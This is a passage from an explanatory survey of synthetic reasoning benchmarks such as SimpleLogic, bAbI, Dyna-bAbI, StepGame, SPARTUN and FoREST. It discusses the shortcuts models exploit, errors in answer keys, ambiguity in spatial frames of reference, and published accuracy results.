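A benchmark's makers could correct the object sizes quite easily, but some shortcuts come from the logic of the problems. Suppose a program generates puzzles about Alice that use only the adjectives "kind", "calm" and "proud". Every puzzle states that Alice is kind and asks whether it follows that she is proud. It also contains one to four different rules, such as "if kind, then calm". The program picks them at random from six possible rules, since each adjective can lead to either of the others.

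The answer is "yes" if the puzzle includes "if kind, then proud", or if it includes both "if kind, then calm" and "if calm, then proud". Counting the possible puzzles gives the following shares.

| Number of rules | Possible puzzles | Puzzles with the answer "yes" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |

A system could answer "yes" whenever there are three or four rules and "no" otherwise. If each number of rules is equally common, it will be right 74% of the time without reading the rules. Suppose a second program generates puzzles from the same six rules, but half of its puzzles with each number of rules have the answer "yes". The rule-counting system would score 50% on these puzzles, while a system that follows the rules would score 100% on both sets.

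Adding a rule to a puzzle can make a new conclusion provable but can never undo a proof. Puzzles with more rules therefore tend to have more "yes" answers unless somebody deliberately prevents it. This pattern arises in the first program even though nobody made a mistake in writing it.

### The same problems, sampled in two ways

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found this kind of shortcut in a real experiment. Their problems, called SimpleLogic, resemble the puzzles about Alice but use 5 to 30 adjectives, up to 120 rules with one to three conditions each, and proofs up to six steps deep. BERT, a fairly small pretrained model, had to label each conclusion true or false.

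Zhang and colleagues first showed that BERT could in principle do the task. They set a BERT model's weights by hand so that it applied the rules one step per layer, and this model solved every problem with a proof of up to ten steps. So if a trained BERT failed, it was not because the network was too small.

Two programs generated the training and test problems. One picked facts and rules at random and then computed which conclusions followed. The other first selected at random which adjectives should be true and then picked facts and rules to fit. Either program can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but they differ in how often they produce particular kinds. Each program's training and test sets together contained 560,000 problems. The table gives BERT's accuracy by the number of reasoning steps.

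| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.4 | 95.6 |
| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 80.3 | 55.2 |

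BERT's accuracy dropped to 57% when a different program picked the problems. A model that had learned the rules of logic would not have dropped this way, because the rules are the same for every problem. The tests that matched the training data, taken alone, would have suggested that BERT had learned to reason. Training on problems from both programs did not solve this, since accuracy on six-step problems fell back to 55% after a slight change to the answers-first program.

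The number of rules was one of the shortcuts. In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" for about half of the problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues built a version with equal numbers of true and false answers for every number of rules up to 80. The BERT trained on the ordinary rules-first data scored 88.3% on this version's six-step problems, compared with 95.5% on the ordinary ones, so it had been relying on the number of rules. A BERT trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on the answers-first test, up from 57.3%, but still far below what following the rules would achieve.

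Removing every shortcut in this way isn't practical. To balance that one feature, Zhang and colleagues had to generate ten times as many problems as they kept. Other features also predict the answer, such as the number of facts and the average number of conditions in a rule, and they predict it better in combination. Among problems with exactly 15 facts, 91% of the answers were "true". Among those that also had 58 rules and a certain average rule length, 99% were "true". Balancing this one combination would require at least 56 times as much data. There may be many more features that nobody has thought of.

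Zhang and colleagues expected their conclusion to extend to other neural networks, but they tested only BERT, which answered without writing out any steps. A modern model that works through a proof line by line might learn something closer to the actual rules. But if the test comes from the same generator as the training data, a model can still score as well by using a shortcut as by reasoning.

Small shortfalls can be informative when a test has no noise. SimpleLogic has none, and the hand-built BERT made no errors on it, so the trained model's 95.5% was already a hint that it was solving the problems some other way. Every bAbI question is also supposed to have a clear answer, so the benchmark's 95% pass mark is generous.

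### Dyna-bAbI: old skills in new combinations

The bAbI tasks mostly test skills one at a time. In *Dyna-bAbI*, Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) asked whether a model that has learned the skills separately can use them together. They wrote a new version of the generator that lets a user choose which events, language features and question types a story may contain. They trained models on the original tasks and tested them on new stories that combined the same elements in new ways. For example, one original task has people carrying objects, such as milk, and another has pronouns but no objects. A new story can have both, so the reader has to work out who "he" is to find the milk.

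EntNet and STM were designed specifically for tasks like bAbI. BiDAF was a general question-answering model without pretraining, and RoBERTa and T5 were pretrained models. The table shows their accuracy in percent on mixtures of seven and of twelve tasks. BiDAF and RoBERTa could only copy answers out of the story, so they could not be tested on the larger mixture, which includes yes/no and counting questions.

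| Model | Seven original tasks | New combinations of the seven | Twelve original tasks | New combinations of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntNet | 96.8 | 22.2 | 96.2 | 32.0 |
| STM | 99.4 | 26.7 | 99.3 | 35.7 |
| BiDAF | 99.98 | 30.5 | – | – |
| RoBERTa | 99.98 | 57.7 | – | – |
| T5 | 99.8 | 62.7 | 99.5 | 67.4 |

STM had the best published results on bAbI at the time, yet it did far worse than the pretrained models on the new combinations. With only two tasks in the mixture, the pretrained models and BiDAF still scored 97% or more, while EntNet and STM fell to around 70%. This difference was not visible in the original scores. Model rankings on bAbI also match those on natural benchmarks poorly, as a later section explains.

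The new questions were new combinations, but they were also harder in other ways. In the twelve-task mixture they required 3.7 facts on average, more than almost any of the original tasks. The original training data also lacked examples of some inferences the new questions required. It includes stories in which one person hands something to another, but no questions about where the two people are, so a model may not learn that they must be in the same place. For example, when Mary goes to the garden and gives Fred the milk, a model never has to work out in the original tasks that Fred is in the garden.

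Tamari and colleagues therefore tried better training data for T5. Adding questions about the whereabouts of people and objects to the original stories tripled the training data for the seven tasks, to about 190,000 questions, but raised T5's score on the new combinations only from 63% to 72%. Training on a new, more varied set of only 17,000 questions raised it to 96%. For the twelve tasks, about 25,000 varied questions raised the score from 67% to 85%. Much of the original failure was thus due to monotonous training data, not to a fixed limit of the model.

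Even after the varied training, T5's knowledge was inconsistent. It was fairly good at questions like "Where is John?" but very poor at the equivalent yes/no questions. On some questions about people who might be in one of two places, its accuracy was close to zero, well below chance. A person who knows that John is in the kitchen can also answer "Is John in the kitchen?", so T5's correct answers to "Where is John?" were apparently weaker evidence of understanding than a person's would be. This fits Winograd's view that the parts of language don't separate neatly.

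### How bAbI filled up, and how current models do

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score too close to the maximum to be told apart. bAbI began to saturate within a year. Lee, He and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning in Vector Space*, reported near-perfect accuracy in every category, including positional reasoning and path finding. *Reading Comprehension using Entity-based Memory Network* (2016) pointed out that anyone who works out the entities and rules behind the data can easily get 100%. Weston and colleagues had anticipated such solutions and considered them irrelevant, because the tasks were meant to test whether a system can learn.

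Learning systems also caught up, with the query-reduction network averaging 99.7% in 2017 and STM 99.85% in 2020, according to the comparison by Yang, Ishay and Lee. Both used 10,000 training questions per task. Weston and colleagues had set the goal of succeeding with 1,000 or fewer, and without being told which sentences support each answer. With 1,000 questions, the query-reduction network averaged only 90%. These systems therefore saturated an easier version of bAbI than its makers intended.

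An average can also hide a failure on one skill. The model in *A Framework for Inference Inspired by Human Memory Mechanisms* (2023) had error rates below 1% on most tasks, but it got 48% of the basic induction questions wrong, with similar results in all ten training runs. Over twenty tasks, that failure lowers average accuracy by only 2.4 points.

bAbI has been harder for pretrained models not trained on its tasks. In *BABILong*, Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024) hid bAbI's sentences inside long passages from books, and also tested models on the stories alone as a baseline. In the baseline test, median accuracy was 99% on questions that need one fact, 64% with two facts, 38% with three and 28% on counting. Only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered at least 85% of the two-fact questions correctly. GPT-3 had scored 91% on counting in tests by Yang, Ishay and Lee, so the 28% probably reflects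 differences in prompts and in the choice of models, many of which were small, as well as trouble with counting.

Small models still do badly on the harder tasks without fine-tuning. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) tested two open models with about seven billion parameters on three-fact questions, with no added text. Qwen2.5 scored 20% and Olmo 3 scored 31%. The question ("Where was the apple before the kitchen?") rules out one of the usual six places, so guessing among the other five would score about 20%. After fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples, Qwen2.5 reached 95% and Olmo 3 reached up to 99%.

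All these models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so the low scores may partly reflect the same handicap GPT-3 had on deduction. The high scores are ambiguous too. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to chain three facts, give answers in the expected form, or use shortcuts in the stories, and a test from the same generator can't show which.

The strongest systems do much better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BABILong* page, which collects answers from 83 language models, now lists even the version with long passages as saturated. Systems that combine a language model with formal logic also do well, and people no longer have to write the rules by hand. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) describes a system that learns its rules from examples, and reports that it solved tasks including induction, size reasoning and path finding.

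Doing well on bAbI does not require a powerful model. Kuratov and colleagues fine-tuned 137-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 with added memory, separately on each task. On long passages, these small models clearly outperformed GPT-4, which was far better at almost every other task people use language models for.

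## Spatial puzzles: working out where one object lies from another

The best memory network of 2015 did worst on path finding and positional reasoning, the two bAbI tasks about where things lie in relation to each other. Several later synthetic benchmarks focus on such problems. A story gives the relative positions of some pairs of objects, and the question is about two objects that usually don't appear in the same sentence. The reasoning is easy to define because a program can compute the answer by adding the relative positions.

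### Adding up steps on a grid

A solver can treat each stated relation as one step on a grid. "Right" is (1, 0), "above" is (0, 1), "upper right" is (1, 1) and "lower left" is (−1, −1). To find where one object lies from another, the solver adds the steps along the chain that links them and looks at the signs of the total. A total of (3, 2) means "upper right", (−2, 0) means "left", and (0, 0) means that both objects are on the same square.

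Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, print a five-sentence story that works well as an example. With the wording shortened, it goes:

1. Q is to the right of O.
2. Q is toward the top left and M toward the bottom right.
3. X is on top and E is beneath it.
4. O is at the upper right of E.
5. W is to the right of M and below it.

The question is where W lies from E, which takes four hops.

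| Sentence used | Step | Position reached |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | E at (0, 0) |
| 4 | (1, 1) | O at (1, 1) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | Q at (2, 1) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | M at (3, 0) |
| 5 | (1, −1) | W at (4, −1) |

W is four squares to the right of E and one below, so the answer is "lower right". The arithmetic is trivial. It is harder to notice that sentence 3 is useless and that the others have to be taken in the order 4, 1, 2, 5. Most people looking at the finished grid would probably say W is to the right of E, since it is only about 14 degrees below the horizontal, but in the answer key any direction off the exact horizontal or vertical is diagonal.

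### How StepGame works

The story comes from StepGame, a benchmark that Shi, Zhang and Lipani (2022) built because they distrusted the high scores on bAbI's spatial tasks. They found that 23% of the test questions on positional reasoning also appeared in the training data. For path finding, the overlap was 80% when they compared only the questions and the sentences needed to answer them. The tasks also used just four relations, and one or two sentences were always enough to answer a question.

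StepGame has nine possible answers: the four main directions, the four diagonals and "overlap". Its objects are the 26 letters of the alphabet. The generator picks some letters, links them in a chain with randomly chosen relations, and picks two of them for the question. It then turns each link into a sentence and shuffles the sentences. There are 10,400 possible questions with one link, before any variation in wording, and over 23 million with two. As a result, the training and test data share only one-link questions.

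Shi and colleagues collected the sentence templates by showing crowd workers a picture of two objects and asking them to describe how the objects were placed. They threw out bad descriptions, showed the good ones to the next round of workers with instructions not to repeat them, and continued until nobody found a new one. This produced 23 to 27 templates for each relation, some of which use compass points or clock positions ("J is at O's 6 o'clock").

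The test stories also contain three kinds of distracting facts, none of which changes the answer. Some branch off the chain to new letters, some form a separate chain, and some add a second route between letters in the original chain.

Researchers usually describe StepGame questions as having one to ten hops, but this number is the length of the chain in the story. *QSTRBench* (2026) notes that the ten-hop questions can need fewer than ten steps. The example above has five links but needs only four hops. If every pair of letters is equally likely to be chosen, a question about a ten-link chain needs four hops on average, and only one in 55 needs all ten. A fall in accuracy on longer stories therefore reflects both longer chains of reasoning and more sentences to ignore.

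Shi and colleagues trained several neural networks, including their own TP-MANN, on stories with one to five links and no distracting facts, then tested them on stories with such facts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | Two spatial bAbI tasks | StepGame, 1 link | 5 links | 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM | 98.9 | 53.4 | 15.1 | 11.8 |
| TPR-RNN | 98.8 | 70.3 | 24.8 | 12.7 |
| TP-MANN | 99.9 | 85.8 | 31.3 | 21.5 |

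Guessing evenly among nine answers would score 11%, so STM, which nearly solved bAbI, did no better than chance on ten-link stories. It also missed almost half of the one-link questions, where a single sentence contains the answer, so varied wording and distractions must have caused many of its errors. A pretrained model handled the wording better. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi (2022) trained BERT on StepGame in *Transfer Learning with Synthetic Corpora for Spatial Role Labeling and Reasoning*, and it scored 98% with one link but still only 34% with ten.

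### One question, three defensible answers

Grid addition assumes a particular meaning for direction words, and other benchmarks assume different meanings. In a bAbI story by Weston and colleagues, a triangle is to the right of a blue square, and a red square is on top of the blue square. The question is whether the red square is to the left of the triangle, and bAbI's answer is "yes".

On the grid, the blue square is at (0, 0), the triangle at (1, 0) and the red square at (0, 1). The step from the triangle to the red square is (−1, 1), which is "upper left". In StepGame that would be the only correct answer, and plain "left" would count as a mistake.

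SPARTUN, a synthetic benchmark that Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi created, uses logical rules instead of a grid. Only two of its published rules can connect two objects by way of a third:

- If X is left of Z, and Z is left of Y, then X is left of Y. This also works for the other directions, but both facts must have the same direction.
- If X is inside Z, Z is left of H, and H contains Y, then X is left of Y. Again, any direction will do.

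The remaining rules restate a fact with the objects swapped ("the blue square is left of the triangle") or rule out its opposite. Applied to the bAbI story, they establish that the red square is above the blue square and that the blue square is left of the triangle. The first rule doesn't apply because these directions differ, and the second doesn't apply because nothing is inside anything else. So the rules support neither "yes" nor "no". SPARTUN avoids such cases by asking only about pairs of objects for which at least one relation follows. In Prolog, these rules would probably return "no" to bAbI's question, but only because Prolog treats whatever it can't prove as false.

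Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *SpaRC and SpaRP*, discuss a similar case, in which A is left of B and B is above C. StepGame's rules place A to the upper left of C, while SPARTUN's rules give no direction. Rizvi and colleagues consider both conclusions valid and trace the difference to three design choices about each benchmark's objects and relations.

The most important choice in these puzzles is whether "left" means directly left, at the same height, or anywhere to the left, including higher or lower. StepGame uses the strict meaning and SPARTUN the loose one. A "yes" answer in bAbI requires a mixture of the two.

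| Directions in the story | "Left" in the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Somewhere to the left | yes |
| Exact | Directly left | no |
| Loose | Either | can't tell |

If "on top of" in the story means only somewhere above, the red square could be to the right of the triangle. The answer "yes" therefore follows only if the phrase means directly above. The red square is also higher than the triangle, so "left" in the question must mean somewhere to the left, not directly left. People mix strict and loose meanings like this all the time, usually without noticing. A pretrained model that answers "no" may have used the strict meaning for both phrases.

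Benchmark designers also choose whether objects are points or have a size. Suppose the blue square is one unit wide and the triangle begins one unit to its right. A red square five units wide could rest on the blue one and extend over the triangle, so it would not be to the left of the triangle in any useful sense. This can't happen in StepGame, where letters behave like points, but SPARTUN's objects have sizes.

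Benchmarks also differ on whether every step has the same length. This has no effect on the bAbI question, but it does on the four-hop example from StepGame. On the way from E to W, the chain goes up once and down twice. If O were three squares higher than E instead of one, W would end up above E, and the answer would be "upper right". The story gives no distances, so "lower right" is correct only if all the steps are equal. SPARTUN doesn't assume this, and draws no conclusion when a chain goes left and then right. (All three benchmarks also assume a fixed viewpoint, which is a separate matter.)

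Rizvi and colleagues made one version of StepGame without equal steps and another that also gives the objects sizes, and they explained the assumptions in the models' instructions. GPT-4 got 24% of answers exactly right on the original, 24% without equal steps and 22% with sizes as well. With partial credit, it scored 41, 35 and 33. Changing the assumptions altered many of the correct answers but made the test only somewhat harder.

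The sample instructions in Li and colleagues' paper explain how to translate clock positions and compass points into the answer options, but they leave out the convention that all steps are equal. A model has to infer it from the sample answers or from "overlap" being one of the options.

### The errors in StepGame's sentences

StepGame's answer key comes from the generator's record of the chain, so it is right only if the sentences match that record. Li and colleagues checked all 214 templates and found that 14 produced sentences that did not match.

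Several of these templates swapped the two letters, so a sentence meant to put one letter to the right of another could put it to the left. One template placed a letter diagonally above itself. Another still mentioned "Object A", presumably left over from the crowd workers' picture. One sentence, which put a letter "to the right and above" another at about 45 degrees, was used for "upper right", "lower right" and "upper left". Readers could not tell which of these the answer key assumed, so Li and colleagues removed the questions that used it. They blamed the errors on poor quality control over the crowd workers' answers.

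Small error rates add up in long stories. Without distracting facts, 7.6% of one-link stories and 54% of ten-link stories contained a faulty sentence, almost exactly as expected if each sentence had a 7.6% chance of being faulty. With distracting facts, the share rose from 20% of one-link stories to 74% of ten-link stories.

Fewer answers were wrong than these figures suggest. A faulty sentence doesn't change the answer if it isn't on the path between the two letters, or if the total still has the same signs. Yang, Ishay and Lee's combination of GPT-3 and a logic program had scored 93% on one-link stories and 88% on ten-link stories in the original data. When Li and colleagues ran the same method on 1,000 corrected questions, it made two errors.

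One of those two is debatable. A sentence placed H between 2 and 3 on a clock face with E at the center. The answer key has "upper right", but GPT-3 translated the sentence as "right". Halfway between 2 and 3 is only 15 degrees above the horizontal, which is closer to "right" than to the 45-degree diagonal of "upper right".

### Reading one relation and chaining many

With the corrected data, Li and colleagues could also compare how well a model reads single sentences with how well it combines them. They first asked models to extract the relation from each of 200 sentences, one per remaining template. They then gave the models whole stories and asked directly for the answer. The last four columns give accuracy in percent.

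| Model | Sentences misread (of 200) | 1 link | 2 links | 5 links | 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8 | 62 | 43 | 29 | 20 |
| GPT-3 (Davinci) | 2 | 77 | 42 | 25 | 22 |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 100 | 70 | 40 | 25 |

GPT-3 misread only 1% of the sentences but got 78% of the ten-link questions wrong. It also got 23% of the one-link questions wrong, perhaps because some of them require reversing the stated relation. For example, if J is to the upper right of B, the question may be where B is relative to J.

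GPT-4 did much better when it wrote out its work. In one experiment, it had to find the next useful sentence, restate it simply and calculate the new coordinates at every step, and its score on ten-link stories rose from 25% to 65%. It reached 95% with a procedure that first explored several possible chains of letters and kept the promising ones. GPT-4 answered only 20 questions of each length, so each question is worth five percentage points, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

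These models are now several generations old. *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2026) tested newer ones, which answered either from the story's text or from a grid. A model extracted the relations from the story, and a Python program placed the letters on the grid. The grid omitted letters that the model judged irrelevant to the question.

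| Model | Text, 1 link | Text, 5 links | Text, 10 links | Text, average of all lengths | Grid, average of all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 | 36 | 27 | 45 | 87 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94 | 65 | 50 | 67 | 84 |
| GPT-5.1 | 99 | 79 | 58 | 74 | 88 |

The three models' average scores differ by about 30 points with text alone but by only four with the grid, where Llama, the weakest on text, overtakes Qwen. So the models differ much more in how well they track positions than in how well they read the sentences. But on one-link stories, GPT-5.1 fell from 99% to 92% with the grid, since converting a story into a grid can introduce mistakes that a direct answer avoids.

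The grid results are also relevant to how hard StepGame is for people. Shi and colleagues called the task trivial for humans, whereas Li and colleagues thought people would probably find the ten-link stories challenging. Both may be right, since the task is tedious but easy with a pencil and squared paper, while few people could do it in their heads after hearing ten shuffled sentences about the positions of letters.

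Cohn later helped to build *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), a successor to StepGame. Its chains never return to the same square, and a ten-hop question always needs ten hops. GPT-4o scored 60% with two hops and 21% with ten, while the reasoning model o4-mini scored 83% and 52%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro held up best, but their accuracy dropped sharply by 50 hops and was close to guessing at 100. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so these results don't show the limits of today's best systems.

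Models have trouble reading again when stories are very long. McPheat and colleagues also had models translate whole stories for a logic program. With GPT-5.1 as the translator, about 80% of answers were right for ten-hop stories and 30% for hundred-hop stories. Each sentence is still easy to translate, but an error rate of 1% per sentence would leave at least one error in 63% of hundred-sentence stories.

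### What a high score covers

A pretrained model that does well on StepGame without training on it can evidently understand about 200 ways of saying where one letter lies relative to another, find the relevant sentences, and track position along a path that may double back. A high score is much weaker evidence of these abilities in a system designed around the benchmark. Li and colleagues got every answer right without a language model, using a program that matches each sentence to a list of known templates and passes the result to a logic program. Their program can't interpret a sentence that matches none of the templates.

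StepGame also leaves out much of what people normally say about space. Its only distance is a single step, which is never stated, so nothing is described as near, far or three metres away. Its letters can't contain or touch one another. It has no third dimension, so nothing is in front of or behind anything else.

Other synthetic benchmarks cover some of these. SpartQA, released in 2021 by Mirzaee, Kordjamshidi and colleagues, describes scenes with shapes arranged in blocks. Its questions involve containment, touching and distance as well as direction. However, its chains are shorter than StepGame's, and its automatically generated part uses only one expression for each relation. SPARTUN, which followed, has 16 types of relation and more varied wording, and was built partly as training material. One of its stories puts a yellow watermelon inside box three and places box two south and west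 of that box. Even under SPARTUN's cautious rules, this means box two is below and to the left of the watermelon, because everything inside box three shares that box's position relative to box two.

SPARTUN's third dimension is mostly a change of labels. Its scenes come from flat pictures, and Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi produced "behind" and "in front of" by relabelling "left" and "right" in some of them. A model has to learn more words, but the reasoning is the same as for "left" and "right".

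Questions about everyday objects need more than additional spatial relations, because readers also draw conclusions from what they know about the objects, which they can't do with letters on a grid. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi give the example of a lamp hanging on the ceiling. A reader can infer that it is above everything else in the room without being told.

Shores are another example. Someone on the east shore of a lake has the lake to the west, but someone on the east shore of an island has the sea to the east. The answer depends on knowing that a lake's shore surrounds water and an island's shore surrounds land, and adding steps doesn't help. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) trained the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on StepGame questions with one or two hops, then tested it on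 questions like these. It scored 14% at best, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight directions. The same model reached 100% after training on questions about shores and edges.

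## What fixed meanings leave out: "left", "in front of" and other ambiguous words

The spatial benchmarks in the last section treat angles and distances differently, but they all assume one fixed viewpoint. In ordinary speech the viewpoint varies. If someone on the pavement says a ball is to the left of a car, the ball may be on the speaker's left or on the driver's left. Linguists call the viewpoint that fixes the meaning of a direction word its frame of reference. A model can get every answer right on StepGame without having to choose a frame of reference.

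### One scene, three frames of reference

In *Space in Language and Cognition* (2003), the linguist Stephen Levinson distinguished three frames of reference. A relative frame uses an observer's viewpoint, an intrinsic frame uses the reference object's own front, back and sides, and an absolute frame uses fixed bearings such as north and south.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, illustrate the choice with a picture of a car, a ball and a woman. The car faces the left edge of the picture, the woman faces the right edge, and the ball is on the far side of the car from the camera. If the camera points north, at least four descriptions of the ball's position are true.

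| Frame | Viewpoint | The ball is |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | the camera | behind the car |
| Relative | the woman | to the left of the car |
| Intrinsic | the car | to the right of the car |
| Absolute | the compass | north of the car |

Only "north" has an obvious frame of reference. "To the left of the car" is true from the woman's viewpoint but false from the car's, and a reader can't tell from the phrase which viewpoint the speaker means.

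English speakers tend to use their own viewpoint when nobody specifies one. Levelt (1996) argued that language leaves the choice open, and reported that on the same task some speakers consistently used their own viewpoint while others consistently used the objects' own sides. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, use only the absolute frame, whereas English speakers use all three. In *Reference-Based Manipulation* (2026), participants who gave instructions for moving objects often switched frames mid-task without signalling it.

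Even a reader who knows that the observer's viewpoint applies may not know what "in front of" means. A ball has no front, so the observer has to give it one, and languages have different conventions for this.

| Preferred convention in | "In front of the ball" | "To the right of the ball" |
|---|---|---|
| English | between the viewer and the ball | on the viewer's right |
| Hausa | beyond the ball | on the viewer's right |
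| Tamil | between the viewer and the ball | on the viewer's left |

Hausa speakers treat the ball as if it faced the same way as the viewer. Tamil speakers treat it as if it faced the viewer, which reverses both front and back and left and right. English speakers reverse only front and back.

### A cat to the right of a dog

*FoREST* (Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2025) is a text benchmark about the choice of viewpoint. Kordjamshidi had earlier helped create SpartQA and SPARTUN. In one example, a cat is to the right of a dog that is facing the camera. The question is where the cat is from the dog's position, based on the camera's perspective.

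- If "right" means the camera's right, the answer is "right".
- If "right" means the dog's own right, the answer is "left", because a dog that faces the camera has its right side on the left of the picture.

FoREST accepts both answers, but its explanation swaps which reading gives which answer. The explanation would be correct if the question asked for the dog's perspective.

Many sentences of this form have only one reading. Ambiguity depends on whether the reference object has a front of its own and whether it can contain the other object. "The cat is to the right of the box", for instance, might describe a cat inside the box, on its right side. FoREST sorts its reference objects into four types.

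| Typical object | Has its own front | Can be a container | Possible readings | Sentences in the ambiguous set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | yes | no | 2 | 792 |
| Box | no | yes | 2 | 120 |
| Car | yes | yes | 4 | 128 |
| Pen | no | no | 1 | 488 |

The ambiguous set therefore has 1,528 sentences, of which 1,040 are actually ambiguous. Premsri and Kordjamshidi also made a clear set of 2,824 sentences by adding phrases such as "from the cow's perspective" or "inside", with one version for each reading. The sentences about pens and similar objects went into both sets unchanged. The answer to every question is left, right, front or back, from the viewpoint of either the camera or, if the reference object has a front, that object.

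All these sentences come from templates, filled with 20 kinds of object and a few direction phrases. A rule-based benchmark can evidently include ambiguity, as long as the program lists the possible readings and computes an answer for each. StepGame and bAbI deliberately leave ambiguity out, which makes wrong answers easier to interpret.

Ambiguity alone doesn't make the sentences natural, though. One of FoREST's four readings of "A person is in front of the car" puts the person inside the car, towards the front. Few English speakers would describe a driver that way. The program's rules determine which readings are possible, but not how likely anyone is to intend them.

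### Two frames in one chain

The choice of frame matters more when a question requires several facts. Suppose the cat is to the right of the dog, a ball is to the right of the cat, and both animals face the camera. Where is the ball relative to the dog, from the camera's viewpoint? In the table, each "right" means one square on a grid, as in StepGame.

| "Right of the dog" | "Right of the cat" | The ball's position from the dog |
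|---|---|---|
| the camera's right | the camera's right | two squares to the right |
| the dog's own right | the cat's own right | two squares to the left |
| the camera's right | the cat's own right | the same square |
| the dog's own right | the camera's right | the same square |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the answers contradict one another. Each additional sentence with two readings doubles the number of combinations, so a chain of ten would have 1,024. A sensible reader can ignore most of them, because people rarely change viewpoint in every sentence. But the participants in *Reference-Based Manipulation* sometimes changed viewpoint without warning, so a reader can't always assume a single viewpoint throughout.

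This can't happen in StepGame, whose letters have no fronts and can't contain anything, or in bAbI's path-finding task, which uses compass directions. A high score on either test is therefore no evidence that a model can work out whose "right" a writer means.

### How models from 2024 chose a viewpoint

Premsri and Kordjamshidi tested Llama 3 70B, Qwen2-72B and GPT-4o, all from 2024. On the ambiguous set, they counted an answer as correct if it matched any valid reading. For sentences about animals and other objects of the "cow" type, they also recorded which reading the correct answers matched, leaving out cases where both readings gave the same answer. These are the percentages when the models answered without examples or written reasoning.

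| Model | Camera questions: accuracy | Answers that fit the camera's reading | Object questions: accuracy | Answers that fit the camera's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 64 | 48 | 62 | 61 |
| Qwen2 | 96 | 97 | 80 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 84 | 91 | 22 |

Qwen2 may usually have repeated the direction word from the sentence. That would explain, more simply than a change of preference, why its answers seem to follow the camera's reading for one kind of question and the object's reading for the other. If the cat is "to the right of the dog", then "right" fits the camera's reading when the question is about the camera's view, and the dog's reading when it is about the dog's view. Premsri and Kordjamshidi also suspect this. A system that only repeated the direction word would score 100% on the ambiguous set.

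The clear set reveals this shortcut because a sentence and its question can have different stated viewpoints in that set. The next table covers sentences in which neither object is inside the other.

| Model | Camera's terms in both | Object's terms in both | From object's to camera's terms | From camera's to object's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 45 | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| Qwen2 | 95 | 89 | 35 | 29 |
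| GPT-4o | 80 | 89 | 45 | 47 |
| Llama 3, with reasoning | 58 | 57 | 46 | 56 |
| Qwen2, with reasoning | 81 | 84 | 57 | 40 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 82 | 91 | 76 | 53 |

Repeating the word works whenever the viewpoints match. When they differ, it works only if both viewpoints happen to use the same word for the direction. An object can face four ways and the sentence can name four directions, which makes 16 combinations. The words match in four of them: "left" and "right" when the object faces away from the camera, and "front" and "back" when it faces the camera. If all combinations are equally common, a system that copies the word will score 25% in the last two columns. Qwen2 scores 35% and 29%, which is not much better.

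Written reasoning helped GPT-4o considerably, but only in one direction. With it, GPT-4o converted the object's terms into the camera's with 76% accuracy, and the camera's into the object's with 53%. Premsri and Kordjamshidi then tried a prompt that had the models identify the viewpoint and other spatial information before answering. GPT-4o's score rose from 82% to 98% when both viewpoints were the camera's, but its conversion scores fell slightly, to 72% and 49%. Its remaining errors therefore came mostly from converting between viewpoints, not from failing to recognize them.

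The same prompt lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on camera questions in the ambiguous set from 93% to 81%. For cow-type sentences, the model took the object's viewpoint more often (74%, up from 58%), so it had to convert between viewpoints more often and made more mistakes. A model that takes viewpoints into account can therefore score lower on this set than one that doesn't.

Models that work with pictures had similar difficulties. Lee and colleagues showed nine of them computer-generated scenes like the one with the car and asked yes/no questions. When the question didn't specify a viewpoint, most of the models tended to answer from the camera's. When told to use the car's or the woman's viewpoint, all nine did little better than guessing. In a further test across 109 languages, GPT-4o's answers in Hausa and Tamil fitted the English convention better than the one that speakers of those languages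 prefer.

### Results from 2026

Newer models still have trouble with viewpoints, although some of the evidence is hard to interpret. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models written descriptions of simulated homes in eight languages. Some viewpoint questions required converting between compass directions and a viewer's directions. In every language, every model scored less than half as well on viewpoint questions as on simple facts about single objects, except for one very small model that struggled even with the simple facts. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on the simple facts and roughly 25% on the viewpoint questions. Written reasoning raised its viewpoint score by 32 points but lowered that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B by 16.

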